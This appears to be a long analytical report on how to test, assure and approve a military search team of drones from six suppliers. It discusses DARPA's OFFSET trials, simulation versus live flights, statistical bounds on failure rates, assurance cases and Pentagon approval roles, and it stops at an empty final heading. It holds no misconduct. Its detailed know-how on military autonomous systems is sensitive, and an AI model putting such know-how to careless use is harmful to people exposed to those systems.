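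Surrogate aircraft let testers try the software in flight before they risk the final aircraft. The Department of Defense suggests moving from simulated physics to a cheap small drone, then to an experimental fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. For the search team, a surrogate would show how a planner handles late position reports. It would not confirm that two drones can stop in time, because the 29-metre trigger distance depends on how quickly the final drone can brake.

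Mixing real and simulated drones tests fewer physical interactions than the size of the team suggests. If ten of thirty drones are real, only 45 of the 435 pairs consist of two real drones. In another 200 pairs, a real drone may react to a simulated one's reported position, but its camera cannot see the simulated drone and their radios cannot interfere with each other.

### DARPA's OFFSET programme

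The largest public trial of these methods was DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which began in 2017 and held six field experiments (DARPA, 2021, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*). It aimed to let infantry units use swarms of more than 250 drones in cities (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team. Before the last experiment, in November 2021, Janes reported that each team would try to have one operator control more than 200 vehicles.

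Neither team had 250 real machines operating at once. Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 ground robots and aircraft and used up to 174 simultaneously. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that Raytheon's team had planned for at least 250 but had 183 because of "uncontrollable circumstances".

DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small, and Raytheon's team calculated that only 206 of the 240 planned vehicles would fit at the team's own safety distances. Those distances allowed two drones to stand 2 metres apart, although satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 metres. Batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and on 17 November gusts of up to 29 miles per hour disrupted operations. An earlier field experiment had already been cancelled because of COVID-19.

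Northrop Grumman's ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase. Its virtual map lacked the site's trees, so the operator had to mark no-go zones around them by hand. Finding these faults did not require a swarm, but they limited which swarm behaviour the team could test.

OFFSET also used simulation to test equipment that did not exist. Kucinski's *DARPA's Latest Drone Swarm Sprint Focuses on Virtual Environments* describes a call for such synthetic technologies. In one resulting test, real drones flew around real buildings while software supplied the floor plans that a through-wall sensor might have produced. Such a flight is evidence about how to use the sensor, but not about whether anyone can build it.

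Live trials were more informative about the human controllers. IEEE Spectrum reports that they were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in a demanding experiment lasting several days. A constructive simulation could not have measured this, because its operators are simulated too.

### One live shift and twenty simulated ones

Brown and Adams compared drone blockages in a live shift by Raytheon's team with those in simulations of the same mission plan. A blocked drone cannot find a clear path and hovers while its battery drains. In the live shift, on 16 November 2021, the team placed 91 vehicles in the launch area and deployed 74 of them. Brown and Adams ran the plan twenty times in the simulator and compared the first hour.

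| Blockages | Live shift | Simulated average | Standard deviation of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ones at the start of the mission | 31 | 38 | 9.4 |
| Lasting up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 | 23.6 |
| Lasting from 30 seconds to a minute | 46 | 17 | 3.2 |

The correlation between live and simulated results was 0.82 for the number of blockages over time and 0.996 for how long they lasted. Brown and Adams concluded that the simulator is suitable for planning launches. But correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a simulator that produced exactly twice as many blockages in every minute would still have a correlation of 1. The 0.996 also doesn't reflect the difference in the last row, where the simulator produced little more than a third as many of the longer blockages as occurred live.

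Brown and Adams also knew of other differences between the runs. The simulation left out the mock enemy, whose devices disabled many live drones, and the extra orders that the live commander gave to free blocked drones. Because the simulated drones survived, they crowded around a heavily defended building where the live shift had no blockages. The simulator overestimated congestion here, whereas simulation in the cloakroom study underestimated crowding near the exit. An army therefore can't correct for a simulator by always assuming that reality will be worse by a fixed margin. A single live shift also can't show how much live results vary from day to day.

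### Letting each run choose the next

Before the final experiment, Brown and Adams used the simulator to look for better launch arrangements. They chose every setting in advance, including four distances between drones and five options for the number of launch waves, and made 1,600 runs at two sites. An adaptive search instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose the settings for the next.

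Suppose engineers want to find conditions in which two search drones come too close. A program simulates twenty encounters with random speeds, winds and radio delays and records the smallest distance in each. It keeps the five closest encounters, changes their settings slightly and runs them again. Because drones with older position data start to turn later, the program would move towards longer delays and first find drones coming too close at a delay just over 0.15 seconds, even if random missions almost never have such a delay.

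Adaptive search works because near misses indicate which scenarios to try next, but some failures have no near misses. For example, when a duplicated radio message creates a second landing token, everything looks normal until two drones land together. An adaptive search for this failure is hardly better than a random one unless engineers also include the number of tokens in the search's score.

The choice of score can also mislead. In the simulated launches, the drones had the fewest blockages when they stood closest together, but spent much more total time blocked, because they got stuck once and stayed stuck. A search for the arrangement with the fewest blockages would therefore have selected one of the worst.

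The failures that a search finds do not give a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks dangerous conditions. Suppose long radio delays occur in one mission in 10,000, but the search uses them in 500 of its 1,000 runs, and 100 of those runs break the 5-metre rule. The raw rate is 10 per cent. To correct it, engineers weight each failure by how often its conditions occur in use, divided by how often the search chose them:

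$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1000}\times 100\times\frac{0.0001}{0.5}=0.00002,$$

or one mission in 50,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It requires a known frequency for the conditions in real use, which does not exist if an enemy chooses them. Because an adaptive search keeps changing how it picks conditions, engineers must also record the probability of each choice when the program makes it.

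The other 500 runs, with ordinary delays, produced no failures. By the $3/n$ rule, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent in ordinary conditions, which is 300 times the estimate for rare conditions. The search measured an unusual danger well but provides little evidence about an average mission, so the army also needs runs that sample ordinary use.

### When an old result still counts

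An earlier result can support a new configuration if it concerns the same claim in a comparable operating context and engineers can limit what the change affects.

The new claim may differ from the one tested earlier even when the wording is similar, as with average coverage and coverage on every mission. Testers can make old flights more reusable by recording measurements instead of a pass or fail. If they record the smallest distance between drones on each flight, they can later check those flights against a rule that drones stay at least 6 metres apart.

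Context includes the weather, the terrain, the enemy and the amount of human control. Tate and colleagues suggest that successful operation in easier modes, such as close human control, can add to confidence in more autonomous ones. This is reasonable for the parts that both modes use. Flights under close control provide evidence about the brakes and the radio, but not about the planner, because a person was making its decisions.

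The effects of some changes are easy to bound. Under the earlier contracts, 24 surviving drones needed 22.5 minutes to cover 90 per cent of the area. If an update makes each drone search up to 10 per cent more slowly, they need at most 25 minutes, which still leaves five minutes to spare. However, a seemingly modest increase from thirty drones to forty overloads the radio channel, so the separation results for thirty no longer apply. If a supplier retrains a camera's neural network on new pictures, the effects may have no bound unless another mechanism limits what the camera's mistakes can do.

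Tests may remain useful even when their old results no longer apply. Tate and colleagues propose judging a system against an oracle, an independent model of how the system ought to behave. An oracle for the search team could check each recorded mission for distances, boundaries and coverage. It would work for any supplier's release, so the army would have to repeat the runs but not redesign the assessment.

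### How much to discount earlier missions

Suppose the team flew 3,000 missions without a failure before an update and has flown 300 since, also without a failure. Let each earlier mission count as a fraction $w$ of a new one. An observer who initially considers every failure probability equally likely can then be 95 per cent confident that it is below

$$1-0.05^{1/(m+1)}\approx\frac{3}{m+1},\qquad\text{where } m=300+3000\,w.$$

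| Weight of an earlier mission, $w$ | Effective number of missions, $m$ | Upper limit on failure probability | Further clean missions needed to show one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 1 in 1,100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 1 in 600 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 1 in 200 | about 2,400 |
| 0 | 300 | 1 in 100 | about 2,700 |

Based on the same flights, the army meets its limit of one in 1,000 in the first row and misses it by a factor of ten in the last. The 300 clean missions are compatible with every row, so they cannot be used to determine which weight is right. The weight has to come from an analysis of what the update changed, or from how similar updates turned out in the past.

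Frequent updates make the weight more important, because the army discounts the oldest missions again each time. With a release every 28 hours, one team can fly 56 missions between releases. If all of them succeed, the effective total levels off at

$$56+56w+56w^2+\dots=\frac{56}{1-w}.$$

For this total to support the one-in-1,000 claim, $w$ must be at least 0.981, so each update can remove no more than 1.9 per cent of the value of earlier evidence. With ten teams flying day and night, 0.81 would be enough. Reusing evidence therefore makes weekly updates practical only if most updates can be shown not to affect the claim, or if the army flies a great deal.

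A fixed discount is also a crude model of an update, which usually either leaves safety unchanged or breaks something. Suppose one release in twenty is bad and makes the team fail in one mission in 300. A bad release then has a 37 per cent chance of completing 300 missions without a failure. If good releases almost never fail, 300 clean missions reduce the chance that the release is bad from 5 to about 2 per cent. An official who sees only the table might miss the remaining risk.

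Earlier failures need the same treatment as earlier successes. A supplier may argue that an old crash no longer counts because the update fixed its cause, while still counting all 3,000 earlier missions without a failure as evidence. This is justified only if the supplier can show that the repair removed the cause and affected nothing else.

The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends growth curves, which plot measures such as major failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over time and project them forwards. If forced landings fall from eight per 100 missions to four and then two over three releases, extending the curve gives one for the next. But the guidebook warns that most such models do not account for changes in the environment. If the testers moved from windy days to calm ones over the same period, the fall may be due more to the weather than to the software. For the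 six-supplier team, a single curve can also hide one supplier's worsening results if the others improve.

### Interactions that nobody put into the simulator

The central objection to simulation is that it includes only the interactions its builders thought of, while emergent failures often come from those they did not. In the two-drone example, a simulator that treats every other aircraft as flying straight would never show both drones climbing into each other. The objection can be written as a bound:

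$$P(\text{failure})\le P(\text{failure from a modelled cause})+P(\text{failure from an omitted cause}).$$

If the simulator accurately represents the causes of failure it includes, a million failure-free simulated missions can limit the probability of failure from those causes to about three in a million, but they do not limit the probability of failure from causes it omits. Three hundred failure-free live missions limit that second probability to 1 per cent, but they would limit the total to 1 per cent without any simulation. So the army cannot count each simulated mission as a small fraction of a live one and compensate by running more of them. It needs a separate argument that the omitted causes are rare.

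The guidebook is inconsistent about simulation. In one place, the Department of Defense presents it as a way to cover all operational conditions. Elsewhere, the department warns against relying too much on simulated results and calls simulation a complement to live testing, which is the more defensible position.

Defenders of simulation can reply that engineers can use live trials to correct the simulator as well as to count failures. Suppose the simulator assumes a radio delay of 0.05 seconds, and a live flight records 0.12. By the earlier calculation, the drones then start to turn at 5.6 metres instead of 7. They may still keep the 5-metre rule, but the engineers now know the simulator is wrong, and they can correct it and rerun every earlier mission overnight. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of results as well as their average. A delay that is usually short but occasionally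 very long can be far more dangerous than a steady delay with the same average.

This reply works for omissions whose effects the instruments record during a trial. Brown and Adams could see the effect of the missing enemy by comparing maps of where drones got stuck. But an interaction that occurs in one mission in 10,000 has a 3 per cent chance of appearing in 300 live missions, and an interaction that needs forty drones will not appear in a trial with ten.

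The comparison is also a harder test if engineers make their prediction first, because they can usually adjust a simulator until it reproduces a flight that has already taken place. For the search team, they could adjust the simulator to match flights with five and ten drones, publish its predictions for twenty, and then fly twenty. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust it somewhat more for thirty drones, and a weaker reason to trust it for forty, because of the overloaded radio channel.

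## Assurance cases built from reusable parts

Before the search team flies, the army may have contracts, proofs, simulation results, monitor tests and flight records, each supporting a different statement. The official who decides whether the team may fly needs to see how together they support the claim that the drones keep 5 metres apart. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so someone else can check it.

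### From the top claim down to the evidence

Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes as widely used in industry. The diagram starts with a top claim. A strategy explains how that claim divides into subclaims, which divide further until evidence supports each one. Engineers also attach the context in which a claim should hold, their assumptions, and their justification for a strategy. A diamond marks a claim they have not yet developed.

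For the separation rule, the top claim could be that two drones come within 5 metres of each other in at most one mission in 1,000. The context is a team of thirty drones of six types, with a list of their software versions. The strategy is the earlier calculation with contracts, which shows that if corridors are 12 metres apart and each drone strays at most 3 metres, two drones stay at least 6 metres apart. The army then divides the permitted failure probability among four subclaims.

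| Subclaim | Share of 0.001 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The allocator keeps corridors 12 metres apart | 0.0001 | A proof, and tests of the installed program |
| 2. Every drone stays within 3 metres of its centre line | 0.0003 | Each supplier's flight records |
| 3. Wind and position errors stay within the assumed limits | 0.0005 | Weather rules for launch, receiver tests |
| 4. The drones do not affect each other in ways that make the first three subclaims false | 0.0001 | Hazard analysis, radio calculations, team flights |

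Subclaim 4 is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear in the calculation of distances. Calinescu and colleagues include a similar claim in a small heating-system example. They divide the claim that the system's software is safe into claims about the control function, the monitoring function and the independence of the two. Simulation supports the first, testing the second and a formal proof the third. Without the third claim, the safety case wouldn't rule out a single fault that disables both the control and the monitor that should detect the problem.

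The case also has to cover what happens when its conditions no longer hold. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the top claim into safety within the defined operating conditions and safety outside them. For the drones, the second part would cover jamming, and the evidence might be the contract to land at once. But that contract required corridors 20 metres apart, so an army that kept them 12 metres apart could not support this part of its case.

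Much of this structure is reusable. An argument pattern is an assurance case with blanks for the system's name, hazards and evidence. Calinescu and colleagues helped build a catalogue of these patterns to make cases easier to write. A seventh drone supplier could fill in the pattern for subclaim 2 instead of writing a new argument. However, if the pattern omits a hazard, every supplier that uses it is likely to omit the same one.

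### The suppliers' modules and the integrator's argument

The notation lets engineers divide a large case into modules, and a claim in one module can refer to a claim argued in another. Each supplier can write the module for its own drone and refer to the allocator's module for the assumption that no corridor bends too sharply. After an update, the supplier revises its own module. The integrator, who is responsible for the whole team, can check whether the modules' assumptions and guarantees match, without rewriting six arguments.

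The University of York has worked towards this in its CyPhyAssure project, which aims to build modular assurance cases for robots in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A checker of this kind could detect that one supplier's module assumes a position error of at most 1 metre while another module guarantees only 2 metres, but it would miss any assumption that nobody had written down.

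That leaves the integrator with subclaim 4, the hardest of the four to support. The army would need about 30,000 missions with the whole team, all without such a failure, to show by testing alone that unwanted interactions cause fewer than one failure in 10,000 missions. One team flying day and night would take 20 months to complete them, and any release during that time might change the interactions. The integrator therefore has to argue that the list of possible interactions is complete or nearly complete.

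Checking shared resources instead of pairs of drones shortens the list. Six drone types form 21 kinds of pair, but they may affect each other mainly through the air, the radio channel, the landing pad, the positioning signal and the operator's attention. For the radio channel, each supplier can guarantee a maximum sending rate, and the integrator can add these rates up. Thirty drones just fit on the channel, so the claim that it has enough capacity fails with forty, even though every supplier's module is still correct. If the integrator forgets a resource, such as map software that three suppliers bought from the same company, the case still looks complete.

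*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, considers two systems that work well alone but have a problem when they meet. It is unclear whose fault the problem is and which system should change. Telling every system to give way doesn't solve this, because inaction can also be dangerous, and an enemy could exploit a drone that always gives way. Dstl concludes that there are "no good answers to these questions" yet. A modular case at least assigns the interaction claim to a named integrator, but the integrator may have no power to make a supplier change its drone.

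### Keeping the case current

Wei (2024) describes the assurance case as the central point of reference for everyone with a stake in a system. It can serve that purpose only if it describes the current system. Each link from a claim to its evidence should therefore record the software version and conditions the evidence came from. When a supplier releases a new version, a program can follow the links from the old evidence and mark every claim that depends on it.

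Every chain of links ends at the top claim, so marking every linked claim for review would reopen the whole case after each of the six weekly releases. The program needs a rule for when to stop. If new tests show that the updated drone still meets its contract, the claims above it need no further review. If the drone now strays 4 metres, the program must continue up the chain and reopen the separation claim.

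Operating data can also be a reason to reopen a claim. Suppose the army assumed that position errors exceed 1 metre in one mission in 1,000, but it records three such missions in the first 500. At the assumed rate, three or more would occur by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the army has good reason to reopen subclaim 3. Confidence rises much more slowly than it falls, because even 500 missions without an error above 1 metre would still be consistent with a rate of six in 1,000.

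Some evidence cannot exist until the system is running. In ENTRUST, a method from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers write a partial case before deployment, and the software completes it as the system adapts. Their example is an underwater vehicle that changes its speed and switches sensors on or off. It should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres, and its sensors should use no more than 120 joules over that distance. When a sensor fails, the software analyses the available settings, chooses one that meets the requirements and adds the analysis to the case. If it finds no suitable setting within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

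The search team could treat replanning in the same way, by checking each new set of corridors before the drones receive it and keeping the result as evidence. However, ENTRUST does not check that the vehicle under control works correctly or that its requirements are right. Calinescu and colleagues assume both. They tried the method on proof-of-concept software for the vehicle and for a currency trading system, neither of which involved a team of machines.

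### DARPA's taxiing aircraft

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to assure systems with learned components throughout their operation. One of the programme's test problems was an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a system in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images and a conventional controller steers it along the centre line of the runway. The danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway, for instance because the controller malfunctions or the camera cannot see the markings.

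*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) turns this into a claim that engineers can measure. Let $\mathrm{CTE}_a$ be the aircraft's actual sideways distance from the centre line. Then

$$|\mathrm{CTE}_a| < 2\ \text{m}$$

throughout the taxi run. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) derives requirements for the neural network from such claims about the whole aircraft. For example, if the controller keeps the estimated distance within 1.2 metres, the network's error must stay below 0.8 metres.

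The aircraft cannot check the claim directly, because its only information about its position is the estimate that may be wrong. The dynamic part of the case is therefore a probability, updated during the run, that the actual distance is within the limit. If the probability falls too low, the aircraft can slow down or stop, but it has little time to do so. At 25 knots, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the centre line drifts sideways at 1.1 metres per second and reaches the limit in under two seconds.

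This was an early attempt to connect an assurance case to a machine's condition from moment to moment. It covered one function of one aircraft and had a single number to keep within bounds. The drone team would need such an estimate for every pair of neighbouring drones, and the errors in those estimates could be related because the drones share a positioning signal.

### Formal verification and a case that rewrites itself

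More recently, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposed a framework that covers the whole life of the system. It connects the assurance case to formal verification before deployment, to monitors during operation and to a process for handling changes afterwards. The paper cites a survey which found that people still maintain most safety cases by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors.

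The example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a second. One model checker confirmed that the 209-state model of the robot's safety controller always has a possible next step. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker used in the cloakroom study, calculated results such as the chance of completing the patrol or entering a forbidden zone.

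The researchers also built a program that runs PRISM whenever an engineer saves the list of properties to check. It then rewrites the argument, with one subclaim for each property and the new result as evidence. This removes copying errors and keeps the case consistent with the latest analysis. But the argument covers only the properties on the list, so if an engineer deleted one that had failed, the new case would omit the failure.

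The later phases exist only as a design. Monitors would reopen a claim when an assumption fails or confidence drops below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would classify each reopened claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first. For now, engineers insert the monitoring links and enter the first model checker's results by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues have therefore shown automatic updating for one kind of evidence about one illustrative robot.

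### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

The safety requirements in the cloakroom study came from AERoS, a process for assuring the emergent behaviour of swarms. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted it from guidance on machine learning because existing robot standards concern individual robots. Each of its six stages produces part of the assurance case:

1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and the intended joint behaviour. They trace how one robot's failure can spread through its neighbours to endanger the whole swarm.
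2. **Safety requirements.** They set measurable limits for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst acceptable case. In the cloakroom, robots had to stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor.
3. **Data.** They decide what each robot may know and which conditions the tests must represent. A cloakroom robot could exchange data only with robots within 5 metres.
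4. **Behaviour.** They write rules for individual robots and test whether the intended joint behaviour emerges.
5. **Verification.** They choose a method for each requirement. A physical test or simulation suits a broken wheel, whereas a probabilistic model suits a limit on how many robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** They install the behaviour on real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and test the swarm again with a way to shut it all down.

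The process is iterative, so engineers who find a problem at one stage return to an earlier one. For the 2023 paper, a safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square. Abeywickrama and colleagues left a worked example of the whole process to future work, along with robots that learn individually.

Some of the requirements show how hard it is to choose verifiable limits. Normally the swarm should have fewer than one hard collision a day, and this number should rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If that means a relative rise, distinguishing it from chance would take millions of collisions. Another requirement gives each trained worker between 5 and 20 robots to monitor, so a swarm of 100 needs at least five workers. The assurance case for a larger swarm would need evidence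 about how those workers coordinate.

AERoS suits the search team better than a method for single robots because it starts from hazards to the whole group. It gives less guidance on ownership. The cloakroom engineers could rewrite every robot's rules at stage 4, whereas the army would have to ask six suppliers to make the changes.

### The American proposal and British practice

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed a common process for the Pentagon. They work in its digital and AI office and at two research organisations that advise it. The framework's top claim is that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

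The process has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, define claims about it and plan how to support them. In the second, they test, correct faults and build the case until the people responsible accept it. In the third, they monitor the system, control its versions and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

The main benefit of a single case is that it combines evidence from separate offices. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, a security team looks for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither asks whether doctored sensor data could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. The two groups would have to combine their evidence to support a claim that the robot moves safely despite hostile inputs.

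The framework does not prescribe methods of testing or acceptable levels of risk, so it is compatible with existing rules and standards, but two programmes could follow it and demand very different amounts of evidence. It also defines assurance as the grounds for confidence, but calls a system "assured" once the relevant people are confident and have accepted the case. A lenient group could therefore declare a system assured on weak grounds. Kapusta and colleagues say that practical use needs more detail.

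Britain has a longer history of safety cases, which its defence ministry's safety standard requires. Dstl asks for evidence about both the product and the process used to make it. A supplier's record of careful work adds some confidence but cannot replace tests of the drone. Dstl's guide also describes more frankly than the American framework how poorly the pieces fit together. In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement for the whole system down to precise requirements for its parts. With learned components, the training data express many requirements only indirectly, so the link from test results to the top claim is weaker.

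Hawkins and colleagues give more specific guidance, with an eight-stage process and an argument pattern for each stage. Their July 2026 edition covers work before deployment and concentrates on one autonomous system at a time. It considers how that system interacts with others, but does not explicitly cover the additional problems that arise when several systems collaborate. It also assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined.

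The method has been used in defence at least once. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, report using it in a demonstration programme for a large uncrewed submarine. Engineers had designed the vessel with linked computer models instead of separate documents, and the assurance team based its case on the same models. King and Nair had struggled to find earlier examples of either approach in real use, particularly in defence. Their case covered a single vessel, so it is evidence that engineers can apply the guidance to a complex military machine, but it does not test the integrator's argument.

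### Confirmation bias and missing interactions

Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft supports her criticism. In September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In his 2009 review for the government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger of fuel near a hot air duct and left more than 40 per cent of the listed hazards open.

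One response is to require arguments against the claim. Dstl tells assurers to try to make the system misbehave, and adds that anyone who finds no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, engineers record doubts, called defeaters, in the case. They must refute each doubt, change the system or argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, a defeater for subclaim 2 might be that the supplier flew only in steady winds, which it could answer by flying in gusts.

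Independent challenge can help because outsiders have less reason to defend the design. But it is not enough. The Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. Challengers need enough time, access to the evidence and some credit for finding faults.

Neither reply fully deals with interactions that everybody has missed. In the braking example, the supplier's update gave its drone stronger brakes, and the drone behind ran into it. The updated drone still stays within 3 metres of its centre line, so the program that tracks changes finds subclaim 2 still valid. If nobody recorded that the follower depends on the leader's braking rate, the program has no link to subclaim 4 and leaves it unmarked too. The diagram then shows every claim as supported, and its neatness may discourage people from looking further.

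The integrator of a modular case therefore needs to search regularly for missing links, through hazard analysis and flights of the whole team. When these reveal a new interaction, the integrator can add it to the pattern so that later teams consider it too. Cases become more complete with experience, but a new type of drone may interact in ways that earlier types did not.

### What a confidence figure is worth

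Putting a number on the whole case would make it easier to compare versions and to set a threshold for reopening claims. The trouble lies in combining the parts. Suppose a case depends on 20 subclaims, and the army is 95 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the confidence that all 20 hold is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

An assurance case might rest on 20 subclaims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The probability that all 20 are true is 0.95 if they all hold or fail together, but zero if no two ever fail together. The army rarely has data on how the subclaims depend on each other, so the probability for the whole case could be anywhere in that range.

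Some methods avoid treating every doubt as an ordinary probability. Dempster–Shafer theory leaves part of the belief uncommitted when evidence is lacking. Baconian methods track how many identified doubts the engineers have eliminated. But a tool that turned this count into a score could be manipulated. An engineer who has answered 18 of 20 doubts could add 20 trivial ones, answer them all and raise the score from 90 to 95 per cent. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed techniques for quantifying confidence and showed that these can give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment.

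An assurance case should use numbers only where data support them. Flight records can put an upper bound on how often a drone strays, and weather records can show how often the wind exceeds 10 metres per second. Whether the integrator has thought of every interaction is a judgement, and the case should explain it in words, because a figure such as 0.95 would hide how little evidence supports it.

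Rough numbers may still help the army decide which evidence to gather next. *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (Mesmer, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022), a report sponsored by the Pentagon, includes arguments for and against each claim and estimates the probability that each argument is "apt", meaning relevant in the present context. In its example, a simulation indicates that a Mars rover's wheels are strong enough, but an expert distrusts the simulation. The method calculates how much a physical test would be worth before anyone pays for it.

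The army could use the same reasoning if an analyst distrusts a simulation of a new drone type. Suppose the drone is 99 per cent likely to be safe if the simulation is apt, and 50 per cent likely otherwise. Using a safe drone gains 10 units, using an unsafe one loses 100, and leaving the drone out gains nothing.

| Probability that the simulation is apt | Probability that the drone is safe | Best choice without a test | Most that a perfect test is worth |
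|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | Leave it out | 8.4 units |
| 98% | 98% | Use it | 2.0 units |

The inputs are still guesses, but here the army can vary them and see whether the decision changes. A test that costs one unit is worthwhile in both rows, so the army can order the test without first deciding how far to trust the simulation. The same guesses would be a poor basis for declaring the drone safe.

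### Whether cases improve decisions

Little direct evidence shows that assurance cases improve decisions. In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out the evidence for and against each. Much of the support came from practitioners' experience, which is useful but cannot show what the same people would have decided without an assurance case.

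Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review concluded that the aircraft's safety case gave false reassurance, but that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This supports the value of careful analysis, though it doesn't show that the analysis has to take the form of a safety case.

A controlled trial could give one group of reviewers the drone team's evidence as an assurance case and another group the same evidence as ordinary test reports. The organisers would remove some evidence, introduce a few false assumptions and leave out an interaction such as the braking problem. They could then compare how many of these flaws each group found, how long each took, and whether each approved a drone team that should not fly.

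## Who approves the whole, and when approval lapses

Someone has to decide, from the assurance case, whether the search team may fly. The armed forces know roughly who decides this for a single type of drone, but when a team comes from six suppliers, several officials each decide part of the question, and possibly none of them decides for the team as a whole.

### Four things that people call approval

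| | What it is | Who provides it for one type of drone | Who provides it for the mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test results, proofs and records that bear on a claim | The supplier and government testers | Whoever pays for flights of the whole team |
| Certification | A technical authority's statement that a product meets a set standard | Boards for airworthiness, weapons safety, network security and so on | Often nobody, because the boards examine products |
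| Permission to field | An order that lets units use the product | The service that bought it | The commander who combines the types, if each type's permission allows it |
| Acceptance of risk | A decision to live with the remaining danger for the sake of the mission | The programme's manager, or someone more senior if the danger is grave | Unclear |

A drone can have one of these without the others. It may have an excellent flight record but no certificate, because its radio uses a forbidden frequency. In an emergency, a commander may accept the risk of flying it anyway, but doing so adds no evidence that it is safe.

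The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a more senior person to accept a larger risk. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but only the service's head of acquisition can accept a high one. These people are all responsible for programmes, however, and the mixed team may not be a programme. Suppose each of six managers accepts a one in 2,000 chance per mission that their own drones will cause a collision. The combined risk is about three in 1,000, which no manager has accepted and which is three times the army's limit, even without counting collisions that arise between types of drone. The standard describes a hazard analysis for systems-of-systems, but it is an optional task that has to be ordered in a contract, and here there are six contracts.

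Even a single product can need many approvals. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum to speed up approval of equipment that stops hostile drones. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum targets four barriers: permission to operate on military networks, radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal review. It requires each to have an owner, a timeline and a way to escalate disputes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some details may have changed.

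Naming an owner for each barrier shows who is causing a delay, but it doesn't give anyone responsibility for the combination. The official in charge of frequencies might notice that a new jammer would cut off the search team's radio. But the four reviews might not reveal that an approved interceptor drone and an approved search drone both climb when they meet.

The Pentagon is now reorganising these roles. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command meant to "fuse procurement with operations", which he wants in place by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, set near-term deadlines for the work in a memo (Vincent, 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

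Responsibility is currently divided among three sets of bodies, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems handles technology and developmental testing, a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, and the armed services would spend most of the procurement money. A Senate committee has proposed a command with its own budget and authority over operational tests. That could give the drone team a single owner, but the same commander would buy, test and use the drones, and would have a reason to want a system to pass its tests after buying it.

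### How updates shorten an approval

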